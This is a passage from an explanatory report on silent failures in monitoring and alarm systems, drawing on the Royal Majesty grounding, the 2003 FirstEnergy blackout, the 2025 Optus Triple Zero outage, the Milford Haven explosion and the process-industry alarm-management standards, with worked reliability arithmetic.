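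The radar map, the officers' main picture of where they were, also took the ship's position from the GPS receiver. The officers marked hourly fixes on a paper chart by hand, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS screen, so the fixes only looked like an independent check. Bainbridge's doubt about keeping logs applies here. On his visits to the bridge, the master compared the chart with the radar map and found that they agreed.

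An automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which recorded course and speed from the GPS, also showed the fault throughout. After 13:12 the recorded course alternated between 197° and 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators later used these entries to work out when the cable had failed.

Two instruments could have exposed the error without using GPS data. The echo sounder, which measures the water depth under the ship, had an alarm that the officers normally set to sound at less than 3 metres. It was still at 0, the setting they used in port to stop it from sounding constantly. At 3 metres it would have gone off several times before the grounding, perhaps giving 40 minutes' warning. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position at the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it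 with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile, which is hard to reconcile with a GPS error of at least 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, so he had no reason to consult it unless he already knew of a failure.

### Checks that share a source

The arrangement on the bridge after the cable failed was roughly this:

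- Gyrocompass and speed log → GPS receiver → autopilot steering, off-track alarm, radar map, hourly fixes on the chart
- Gyrocompass and speed log → autopilot's own estimate → position-comparison alarm
- Radio stations on land → Loran-C receiver
- Sea bed → echo sounder → depth alarm
- Buoys, lights and coastline → radar echoes and lookouts

The entries on the first two lines agreed because they were based on the same two instruments and the same last satellite position, so their agreement was not evidence of where the ship was. Any of the last three lines could have contradicted them.

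A small example with invented figures shows why the number of checks matters less than where they get their information. Suppose a ship has drifted off course. A check can miss this because its input is wrong, which happens one time in 1,000, or because of a fault of its own, such as a misreading, which happens one time in 100. Five checks that share one input all miss the drift with a probability of

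0.001 + 0.999 × (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The chance that all five have faults of their own is negligible, but a bad input defeats them together. A sixth check on the same input would make practically no difference. Now take two checks with separate inputs. Each misses the drift with a probability of about 0.011, so both miss it with a probability of

0.011 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300.

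Two independent checks are therefore about eight times less likely to miss the drift than five that share an input. The Royal Majesty's situation was worse than the example because the failure that corrupted the shared input also caused the drift. The autopilot let the ship wander because its position data were false, so no check that used those data could detect the drift.

A check can also lose its independence when the person making it interprets the result. The radar echo at 18:45 came from a real buoy and did not depend on the GPS, but the chief officer used the GPS-based map to decide which buoy it was. The two buoys had different lights, with the BA buoy flashing four times at 20-second intervals and the AR buoy flashing every 2.5 seconds. Identifying the light before looking at the map would have kept the check independent, though the glare made that difficult.

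### Showing a change of mode

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what its displays and controls mean. When the GPS receiver changed mode, its coordinates changed from measurements to estimates but looked exactly the same. According to *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), the letters DR and SOL were about one-sixth the size of the position figures. The main console did not change, and the receiver did not require anyone to accept the new mode.

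The officers' earlier experience made them even less likely to notice the letters. The ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, which made the letters appear, the radar map jump about and the position-comparison alarm sound. This happened much less often after the company moved the antenna in February 1995. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the crew had come to believe that a stable map was a correct map, but the map also stayed stable in a failure that produced smooth, plausible estimates. The NTSB also suggested that the officers had learned to pay little attention to the letters and had begun to rely on the backup alarm instead of the receiver's own status display. Wiener and Curry had described this reversal in aircraft in 1980 and called it primary/backup inversion.

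Mode confusion also occurred in aviation in January 1992, when an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountainside. French investigators found that the pilots had intended to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the displays for the two modes looked almost identical.

To make mode changes obvious, the NTSB wanted the mode to be visible from the main console and an alarm to sound until someone silenced it. It concluded that either this alarm or the unused external one would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. Someone can still silence a continuous alarm without understanding it, but an officer who is out of earshot when it starts can hear it later.

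### Who or what was to blame

The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It listed weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

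The company, Majesty Cruise Line, had relied on training at sea. The second officer had received three weeks of it, had not been tested on what he learned, and had probably had little practice with malfunctions. The NTSB recommended formal training, regular reviews of officers' performance, secure cables, and watch procedures that use landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position. It asked STN Atlas to build systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to discrepancies and mode changes. It asked Raytheon to make its receivers show their mode and sound continuous alarms, and it asked the standards bodies for an explicit code for dead reckoning.

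It also recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. This would probably have revealed the problem on paper. Engineers would have had to repeat it for each ship, because the equipment connected to an autopilot varies between installations.

Degani puts more weight on the design. He says the crew relied too much on automation, but he sees the real problem as the interaction between people and machines, and between machines. Lützhöft and Dekker go further and reject the idea that the officers missed opportunities to avoid the accident, because, they argue, nothing looked like a warning to the officers. They distinguish data that are available, such as two small letters on a screen, from data that people can realistically observe while busy with something else. They also say comparing GPS and Loran-C coordinates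 without plotting them takes considerable mental work.

Less convincingly, they suggest that the busy departure and the transfer of the harbour pilot to his boat drowned out the chirp. The pilot had left at about 12:30, some 20 minutes before the first interruption and 40 minutes before the final one. The simpler explanation is that the receiver was quiet and in the wrong place.

*Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine *Professional Mariner*, criticizes the NTSB for concentrating on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". The criticism has some merit for the last two hours. The second officer had reports of unexpected lights and a missing buoy, which he was under instructions to pass on to the master, and he gave the master a false answer, though no display required him to.

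Design explains the preceding day and a half much better. For most of that time there was no land or buoy in sight, and the only clues were two small letters, an odd printout and a second receiver that the procedures did not require anyone to consult. The complacency experiments, which the NTSB cited, suggest that most crews would have checked less after three years with a reliable GPS. In its manual, STN Atlas warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. On the Royal Majesty, the position-comparison alarm already did some of this supervision, but it used the same data as the system it was checking.

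### What later standards require

The NTSB published its report while the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, was still reviewing a draft standard for integrated bridges. Later rules address several of the faults. The IMO's 2000 standard for GPS receivers requires a receiver to warn within five seconds of losing position and to keep sending the last known position, clearly marked as such, until it receives satellite data again. At cruising speed, a frozen position would have set off the Royal Majesty's 200-metre autopilot alarm in less than half a minute. Later versions of the data standard include a mode code with a separate value for estimated positions.

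The IMO's 2007 standard for integrated navigation systems requires them to check data by comparing at least two independent sources, where available. That condition has become important because the United States shut down its Loran-C stations in 2010, and ships now often carry a second satellite receiver as backup. Two receivers with separate antennas and cables would have caught the Royal Majesty's loose connector. They would not necessarily catch jamming or false satellite signals, which can affect both at once, so a crew still needs the radar, the echo sounder and the view from the window.

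## Alarm systems that stopped without warning: Ohio 2003 and Optus 2025

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 without notifying the operators. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, two small letters on a screen showed that the ship had lost its satellite position. About two hours after the FirstEnergy software stopped, a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario, an area with some 50 million people. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The timeline comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

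### FirstEnergy's control room

FirstEnergy's operators used an energy management system, software that collects and displays measurements from power lines and substations and lets operators switch equipment remotely. Nobody can follow thousands of measurements at once, so the software sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit.

The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system still collected accurate measurements, and the operators could still control their equipment. Without alarms, though, they could only have followed the grid by repeatedly paging through many displays, and they did not know they needed to. The Task Force pointed out that a company can set up such a system to warn operators when the alarm function itself fails, but FirstEnergy had not done so.

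| Time | Computers and power lines | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | Main server fails; backup takes over | Computer staff get a page, operators do not |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Same again |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
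| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server; alarm program still frozen | Operators hear nothing about it |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line fails for good | No alarm; an operator reports dead screens at 15:42 |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star line disconnects | Too late to stop the cascade |

The computer staff knew about the server failures almost an hour before the operators suspected a problem. When the main server failed, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, which brought the backup down 13 minutes later. After the restart at 15:08, the start-up checks listed every expected program as running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. FirstEnergy said its computer staff did not know the alarm function had failed until an operator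 told them at 15:42. The investigators thought the staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but found no sign that anyone had told the operators.

Meanwhile three major lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was overloaded, as they were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency limits. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

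American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that shared the Star–South Canton line, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about the line's brief disconnection. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, with confirmation from its own equipment at the substation, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP's staff, persuaded by the lack of alarms from FirstEnergy's failed system, decided to treat their own correct data as a "fluke".

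More calls came at about 15:35, from two power plants and a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant said, "I know something ain't right." In the control room, one operator guessed that the trouble was in local distribution or "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but named the wrong line, which added to the confusion. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." At 15:56, after another call about an overload on FirstEnergy's own Sammis–Star line, the operators still thought AEP must have lost equipment.

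The operators had the authority, and under industry policy the duty, to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected would have prevented the blackout. That is about 2 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. It would have been slow, because FirstEnergy could switch off few customers remotely and had no automatic scheme for doing it. The operators did not try because they did not know for most of the afternoon that they had an emergency. After Sammis–Star disconnected, lines and power plants shut down across the region within minutes.

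### Why silence looked like good news

Alarm systems report only trouble, so the screen is just as quiet when the alarm program has failed as when the grid is healthy. As the arithmetic in the background section showed, silence from a good detector is strong evidence that all is well, but only while the detector is working.

FirstEnergy's staff had reason to doubt the alarm system. They told investigators that the alarms had failed before, and one operator said this was not unusual. Even so, nobody had set up a routine check, and the company had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. Other clues included screens that took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, and flat lines on several paper charts, drawn because the computer kept sending the pens the last valid reading.

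Different people held different clues, and the Task Force considered their failure to share information the main reason nobody put the clues together. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The control room also lacked the wall map of lines and plants that many other control rooms had, which might have shown the outages at a glance.

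A lack of alarms can be evidence of a fault if people know how many to expect. If a hypothetical control room averaged six alarms an hour, arriving at random times, the chance of an hour with none would be e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. A program could count alarms and warn operators of such a gap. This would work better in control rooms where alarms are frequent, and the program would have to allow for quiet nights. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, similarly said in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) that people should be suspicious of a system that behaves abnormally well.

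### The software fault

Engineers from GE, which had supplied the software, took about eight weeks to trace the failure to a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. Two parts of the program were supposed to take turns writing to the same piece of memory, but a coding mistake let both write at once if their requests arrived within milliseconds of each other. On 14 August this corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. According to The Register, the engineers could reproduce the crash in the laboratory only by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms. GE then sent a correction to more than 100 utilities.

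A GE manager said the software had run for more than three million hours, or over 340 years, without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed and blamed software makers for ignoring research on building reliable systems. Both could be right, because better design might have prevented a mistake that testing would have missed. But a company that buys software cannot count on its makers to have prevented every mistake. It can arrange to learn within a minute or two that alarms have stopped, whatever the cause.

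GE had earlier objected to accounts that blamed its software for the blackout, arguing in a press release that operators still had access to accurate information (GE, 2004). This was true, but the information helped little because operators had no reason to look for it. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, also refused to treat the software as the cause. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traced the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. For the alarms, the omissions that mattered most were the missing failure warning and the computer staff's failure to tell the operators. FirstEnergy could have corrected either one without knowing that the bug existed.

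### Optus, 18 September 2025

Optus is Australia's second-largest telecommunications company. For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, about three-quarters of its customers' calls to the emergency number 000 (Triple Zero) failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from veteran executive Kerry Schott, who linked two deaths to the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes her findings at length and criticizes them.

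Engineers at Nokia, an Optus contractor, were upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that control which traffic may pass through a network. The first 15 upgrades went well. Before starting the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, but the procedure Nokia had chosen did not include diverting the traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

Phones are meant to switch to a rival network when their own cannot carry an emergency call, but this also failed for many callers. Schott found one significant difference between Optus and the other networks, a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 to solve an earlier problem with one model of phone. Its competitors used between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus has since reset the timer to 600.

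Unlike FirstEnergy's alarm program, Optus's monitoring was running. It tracked Triple Zero calls for the whole country, so normal traffic elsewhere made a collapse in a few regions hard to see. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company normally carries 400 emergency calls an hour, 40 of them from one region, and three-quarters of that region's calls fail. The national count drops from 400 to 370. Random variation in a count of 400 is typically about 20 either way, so a drop of 30 or more would happen by chance in about one hour in 15. The regional count drops from 40 to 10, which would almost never happen by chance. After ten hours the national shortfall would stand out too, if staff knew how many calls to expect, but demand also varies with the time of day and the weather.

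Monitoring at both Optus and Nokia raised an alert during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed that the work had caused a false alarm. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but took the matter no further. The engineers who checked the firewall afterwards did not notice that the rate of failed calls was rising.

Schott found it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because of upgrade work, when the work might be causing a real problem. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous, and that she did not investigate why the engineers' decisions had seemed sensible to them. The objection is fair, because if most alerts during upgrades are harmless, engineers will learn to treat them that way, and telling them to take more care will not change the odds that a given alert is real. A test call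 to Triple Zero after each firewall upgrade would have shown whether emergency calls were working, without requiring anyone to interpret an alert.

Customers gave the clearest warning. The Edge Singapore reported that some told Optus's call centres about the failures early in the day, yet senior teams did not learn of the outage for more than 13 hours. An agent might attribute one such complaint to a faulty phone. But few people dial Triple Zero on any given morning, and fewer still would report a failed call to their phone company, so a second complaint should have been enough to prompt a test.

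The number of failed calls remained uncertain. The Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187* includes a government situation report, written six days later, that gives 624 calls in the three worst-affected areas. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gives more than 450 overall.

### How to check a monitor

Engineers can expose a silent failure in several ways. The simplest is a heartbeat, a regular signal from the monitor to another device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. The heartbeat has to come from the part of the system that does the monitoring. FirstEnergy's main server ran for 27 minutes while its alarm program was stalled, and after the restart the computer listed that program as running. A heartbeat from the server would have shown no fault either time. A signal sent only when the alarm program finished processing an event would have stopped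 at about 14:14.

A watchdog is a timer that the monitor must keep resetting. If the monitor hangs, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the monitor or alerts somebody. It should run on separate equipment, since a check that shares a source with what it checks can fail along with it, as on the Royal Majesty. It also has to alert the right people. FirstEnergy's automatic pages were a kind of watchdog, and they worked on 14 August, but they went to computer staff instead of the operators.

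An end-to-end test sends a known event through the whole chain and checks that it comes out at the other end. In a power control room, a dummy switch could open every few minutes and a program could check that the alarm reached the operators' screens. A phone company could make a test call from each region to the emergency service. The call must follow the same route as a real one, because at Optus a test call to an ordinary number would have gone through.

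Some monitors cannot be tested every few minutes because testing them is costly or disruptive. Somebody then tests them on a schedule, which engineers call proof testing. How often to do it depends on how often the monitor fails without anyone noticing. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and tests come at intervals of T, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, and the monitor then stays dead for the remaining half. The chance that it is dead when needed is therefore approximately

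λT ÷ 2

For a monitor that fails unnoticed once in ten years, λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the chance that it is down at any given moment is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 percent. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.4 percent.

| Time between tests | Chance that the monitor is dead when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 0.014% |
| 1 minute | 0.00001% |

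Without tests, the chance keeps rising, to about 63 percent after ten years. The formula is accurate only when λT is small, staff repair a dead monitor immediately, and every test finds every fault.

The last assumption is often the weakest. Suppose monthly tests can detect 90 percent of possible faults, and the other 10 percent stay hidden until the company replaces the monitor after ten years. The hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, so they add an average of 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2, or 5 percentage points, to the chance that the monitor is down. The detectable faults add less than 0.4 points. Testing daily instead of monthly would barely reduce this risk, but a test that also covered the remaining 10 percent would reduce it by more than nine-tenths.

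The formula also assumes that a monitor is no more likely to fail during an emergency than at any other time. In Ohio the risk was probably higher in an emergency, because the bug required a rare combination of events and alarms on the monitored equipment. A monthly test in quiet conditions would probably not have revealed the bug. Monthly testing would not have helped much once the alarms stopped either, because the first major line failed for good less than an hour later. A heartbeat would have given operators about 50 minutes to start checking their displays by hand before the line failed.

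### What the rules now require

North America eventually made this kind of warning compulsory. Under requirement R4 of NERC's *TOP-010-1*, companies that operate transmission grids must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails. The rule closes both gaps at FirstEnergy, since a monitor must exist and its warning must reach the operators. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* applies the same rule to the coordinators who oversee whole regions.

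The project that produced the rule did not begin until 2009, six years after the blackout, and NERC appointed a new drafting team in April 2015 (NERC, 2015). An early draft called for an "independent" monitor. The drafters later removed the word for clarity, but NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor must not fail when the alarm processor does. The monitor can therefore be part of the same software, as long as a stall in one does not stop the other. The standard also requires companies to show operators when their data are of poor quality. One suggested criterion is a reading that has not changed within a set time, which could have caught FirstEnergy's flat-lining charts.

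A weakness of R4 is that a company can use system specifications as evidence of compliance. Specifications describe the design but don't show whether the monitor works today. Operator logs of regular tests would be much better evidence.

Australian rules require carriers to ensure that emergency calls reach the emergency service at all times, according to the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). This leaves each carrier to decide how to detect calls that fail. An earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, had led to A$12 million in penalties and a government review. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one for a Triple Zero "custodian" to oversee the service from end to end, according to the Department of Infrastructure, but the 2025 failure still occurred.

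Optus agreed to carry out all 21 recommendations from Schott's review, as The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review* reported. On 30 July 2026, ACMA took the company to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the emergency-call rules. The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel's Optus* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. On 11 September, another Optus fault affected users in three states and disrupted some emergency calls. It lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026).

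Schott wanted Optus to encourage customers to test Triple Zero on their own phones, but noted that this contradicts a rule that requires carriers to minimize calls that are not genuine. The rule makes sense because a test call can occupy someone who should be answering a real one. Carriers could run the tests themselves with far fewer calls. One automated call an hour from each of 20 areas comes to 480 a day. The emergency service could route these calls to a machine that confirms they have arrived, although it would then need a separate test to check that a person picks up.

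## The Milford Haven explosion and the standards for control-room alarms

FirstEnergy's operators missed a growing emergency because no alarms reached them. Nine years earlier, on 24 July 1994, two operators at Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

### Five hours of upset

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its report on the explosion in 1997. On the Sunday morning of the explosion, a thunderstorm started a fire in one unit and disturbed others. Staff shut down much of the plant but kept trying to run the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

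A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column in the cracker was shut, although the control system showed it open. The column filled, and its relief valves discharged into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A vessel called the knock-out drum catches liquid before it reaches the flare. The company had changed the drum's pumps without assessing the consequences, and the pumps could no longer empty it quickly. The drum overfilled, liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

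The drum's high-level alarm had gone off about 25 minutes earlier, but the operators did not act on it. The control system had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had ranked 87 percent of them as high priority, including many that only gave information. The ranking therefore did almost nothing to make the drum alarm stand out. The operators were also busy with the column and a compressor, and they had no overview screen to show them that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it.

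The operators had the power to shut the cracker down. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the attempts to keep it running, poor maintenance and the excessive number of alarms among the failures. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a much better chance of using those 25 minutes, though they would not have freed the valve or repaired the pipe.

### What the standards count as an alarm

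In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it into IEC 62682 in 2014. The current versions of the IEC standard and the EEMUA guide are IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). They apply to refineries, chemical works and similar plants, while hospital alarms have a separate device standard.

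ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", according to Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, explains that this excludes messages meant for a maintenance technician and notices that a pump has stopped as planned. Control Global quotes an engineer named Sands, who recalled that when he joined the chemical company DuPont, tanks triggered a high alarm and a low alarm whenever a pump switched on or off. Under the definition, those events should be logged without an alarm.

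The standards describe a cycle of work for keeping alarms to this definition:

- The company writes an alarm philosophy, which sets out its rules for creating, ranking and suppressing alarms and names the people responsible.
- Engineers identify possible alarms. A team then examines each one, decides whether it is justified, and records its priority, set point and expected response. The standards call this step rationalization.
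- Engineers design the details and the displays, install the alarms, and train the operators.
- While the plant runs, staff test and maintain the alarms, measure how many operators receive, and review any proposed change.
- Auditors check, partly through interviews, whether people follow the philosophy.

The review of changes matters because adding an alarm costs almost nothing. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how engineers add alarms as they think of new failures, until so many could sound in an upset that the alarms themselves become a cause of failure.

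### How many alarms one operator can handle

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In the usual definition, given by IChemE, the British-based institution for chemical engineers, a flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a company that sells control systems, sets out typical targets:

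| Measure for one operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| High-priority share of alarms | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 | Over 5 |

Little experimental evidence supports these numbers. *Alarm System Management*, a guidance text on the engineering forum Instrumentation Tools, mentions a study in which operators were overloaded when they had to answer 20 or more alarms an hour and make more than 14 control adjustments. The right limit surely depends on how hard each alarm is to diagnose, but ten alarms in ten minutes leaves only a minute for each.

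Averages can also hide the most dangerous periods. The target of 12 alarms an hour allows 288 a day, so a console that received all 275 of the Milford Haven alarms in 11 minutes, and nothing else that day, would meet it.

### Deciding on one alarm

Suppose a fuel tank overflows at 10 metres. A pump should stop filling it at 8.5 metres, and a separate automatic shut-off closes the inlet at 9.7 metres. An engineer proposes a high-level alarm between these two points. These figures are invented.

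An alarm for a level above 8.5 metres is justified. That level is abnormal, since it means the pump has failed to stop. The operator can respond by closing the inlet valve from the control room, and no other alarm reports the same problem. An alarm at 8.5 metres to report that the pump had stopped would not be justified, because the operator would have nothing to do.

The operator needs about 12 minutes to respond: 2 to notice the alarm, 5 to work out what has happened, and 5 to close the valve and confirm that the flow has stopped. Doubling this to 24 minutes allows for a busy shift. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

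**Where should the set point be?** The pump raises the level by 2 metres an hour, so the liquid rises 0.8 metres in 24 minutes. The level gauge may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The highest safe set point is therefore

9.7 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 8.8 metres.

This is 0.3 metres above the normal stopping point, so the alarm should stay quiet during ordinary filling. If the staff wanted to fill the tank to 9 metres, the alarm would sound on every delivery and they would soon learn to ignore it. To avoid this, they would have to fill more slowly or find a way to respond faster.

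When the level is near the alarm point of 8.8 metres, ripples could set off the alarm repeatedly. The US National Institutes of Health's *Alarm Management* (2022) recommends deadbands for this problem. With a deadband of 0.1 metres, the alarm would clear only when the level fell to 8.7 metres.

**What priority should it have?** NIH describes the most common method as a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time available. A simple version might look like this:

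| If nobody responds | Over 30 minutes | 10–30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor loss of quality | Low | Low | Medium |
| Lost production or damaged equipment | Low | Medium | High |
| Injury or a large spill | Medium | High | High |

The operator has about 25 minutes to respond. If nobody does, the shut-off will interrupt the delivery, so the alarm gets medium priority. Without the shut-off, the tank would overflow and the priority would be high. Choosing high anyway in case the shut-off fails would, if applied to every alarm, push the share of high-priority alarms back towards the 87 percent at Milford Haven.

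The company should not rely too heavily on the operator either. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* states that anyone who claims an alarm and its operator will fail less than one time in ten must design and manage them as a formal safety system. If the pump fails to stop once a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank should overflow about once in 1,000 years. But this estimate holds only if the failures are independent. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's gauge stuck, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound, and a separate high-level switch also failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

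### Suppressing an alarm for a while

While technicians clean the tank's gauge, the alarm may sound needlessly every few minutes. The operator can shelve it, which silences it temporarily under controls that bring it back. IEC distinguishes shelving from taking an alarm out of service for maintenance and from suppression by design, in which software hides an alarm under stated conditions. For example, a program may hide a low-flow alarm while the pump is off.

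Shelving an alarm reduces distraction, but it leaves the operator without a warning if the tank overfills. The danger grows when the reason for silencing an alarm ends and the alarm stays silent, as with the Royal Majesty's depth alarm. With a time limit, operators do not have to remember to restore the alarm, although a limit that expires every few minutes will encourage them to find a more permanent way to silence it. The IEC standard covers displays of shelved alarms, records of shelving, reviews at shift changes and checks for unauthorized suppression. These checks are especially useful because they can reveal which alarms operators no longer find useful.

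Suppression by design depends on the software having accurate information. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, so a rule that hid alarms whenever that valve appeared open would have hidden them when operators needed them.

### How plants measure up

Many plants have far exceeded the target alarm rates. *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design* (Izadi, Shah and colleagues, 2009) reproduced an industry comparison with averages of 36 alarms an hour in oil and gas, 54 in petrochemicals and 48 in power generation, against EEMUA's recommended 6. These figures are old and of little use for judging any single plant, but the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also states that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their existing number. Some organizations struggle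 to do this without leaving operators less aware of the state of the plant.

Alarm measurements can be misleading. Guy Hills compared two companies' alarm data with all three standards in a university thesis and found that high-frequency alarms corrupted the data. A single faulty sensor that triggers an alarm every ten seconds adds 360 alarms an hour, and repairing it can greatly improve a plant's average without making the next alarm flood easier to handle.

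The standards had existed for years when a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, on 20 September 2022. Disturbances in several units had caused vessels to overfill, and the two men released liquid from one vessel onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated, and according to its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, 3,712 alarms went off in the nearly 12 hours before the fire and contributed to delays and errors in the response. Several operators shared these alarms, which averaged about 52 every ten minutes. AIHA (2024), an American association for workplace health specialists, reported a peak of 281 in ten minutes.

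Twelve hours is 1.7 percent of a 30-day month. With no other floods, the refinery would have missed the 1 percent target for that month but stayed well below the 5 percent level that calls for action, and it would have easily met the target over a year. Managers therefore need to examine each flood as well as the monthly share. The refinery's new owner now measures floods daily and monthly, and reviews every case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Board Action Report*.

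### Software that groups or ranks alarms

If one pump failure sets off 30 alarms, software can show the pump failure and hide the other 29. IEC includes methods for this based on logical rules, the plant's operating state and process models. At Toledo, the software would have had to hide or combine 96 percent of the alarms in the worst ten minutes, and about 80 percent in the average ten minutes, to leave a single operator with ten.

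Little evidence has been published on how operators perform with grouped or ranked alarms in real plants. These systems probably save time, because the operator starts with a likely cause instead of a list. But the software then interprets the plant's condition as well as reporting it, which makes automation bias possible. If it identifies the wrong cause, the operator may not look at the alarms that contradict it. Rules written in advance will also work best for the upsets engineers foresaw, and Milford Haven combined a storm, a stuck valve and a modified drum. At a minimum, operators should be able to open a group and see which alarms it contains.

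### Counting alarms and testing responses

Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, object that alarm counts measure the load on operators but show little about whether they can respond to a particular alarm. They argue that at sites that rely only on counts, confidence in the response during a serious upset may rest on "little more than assumption".

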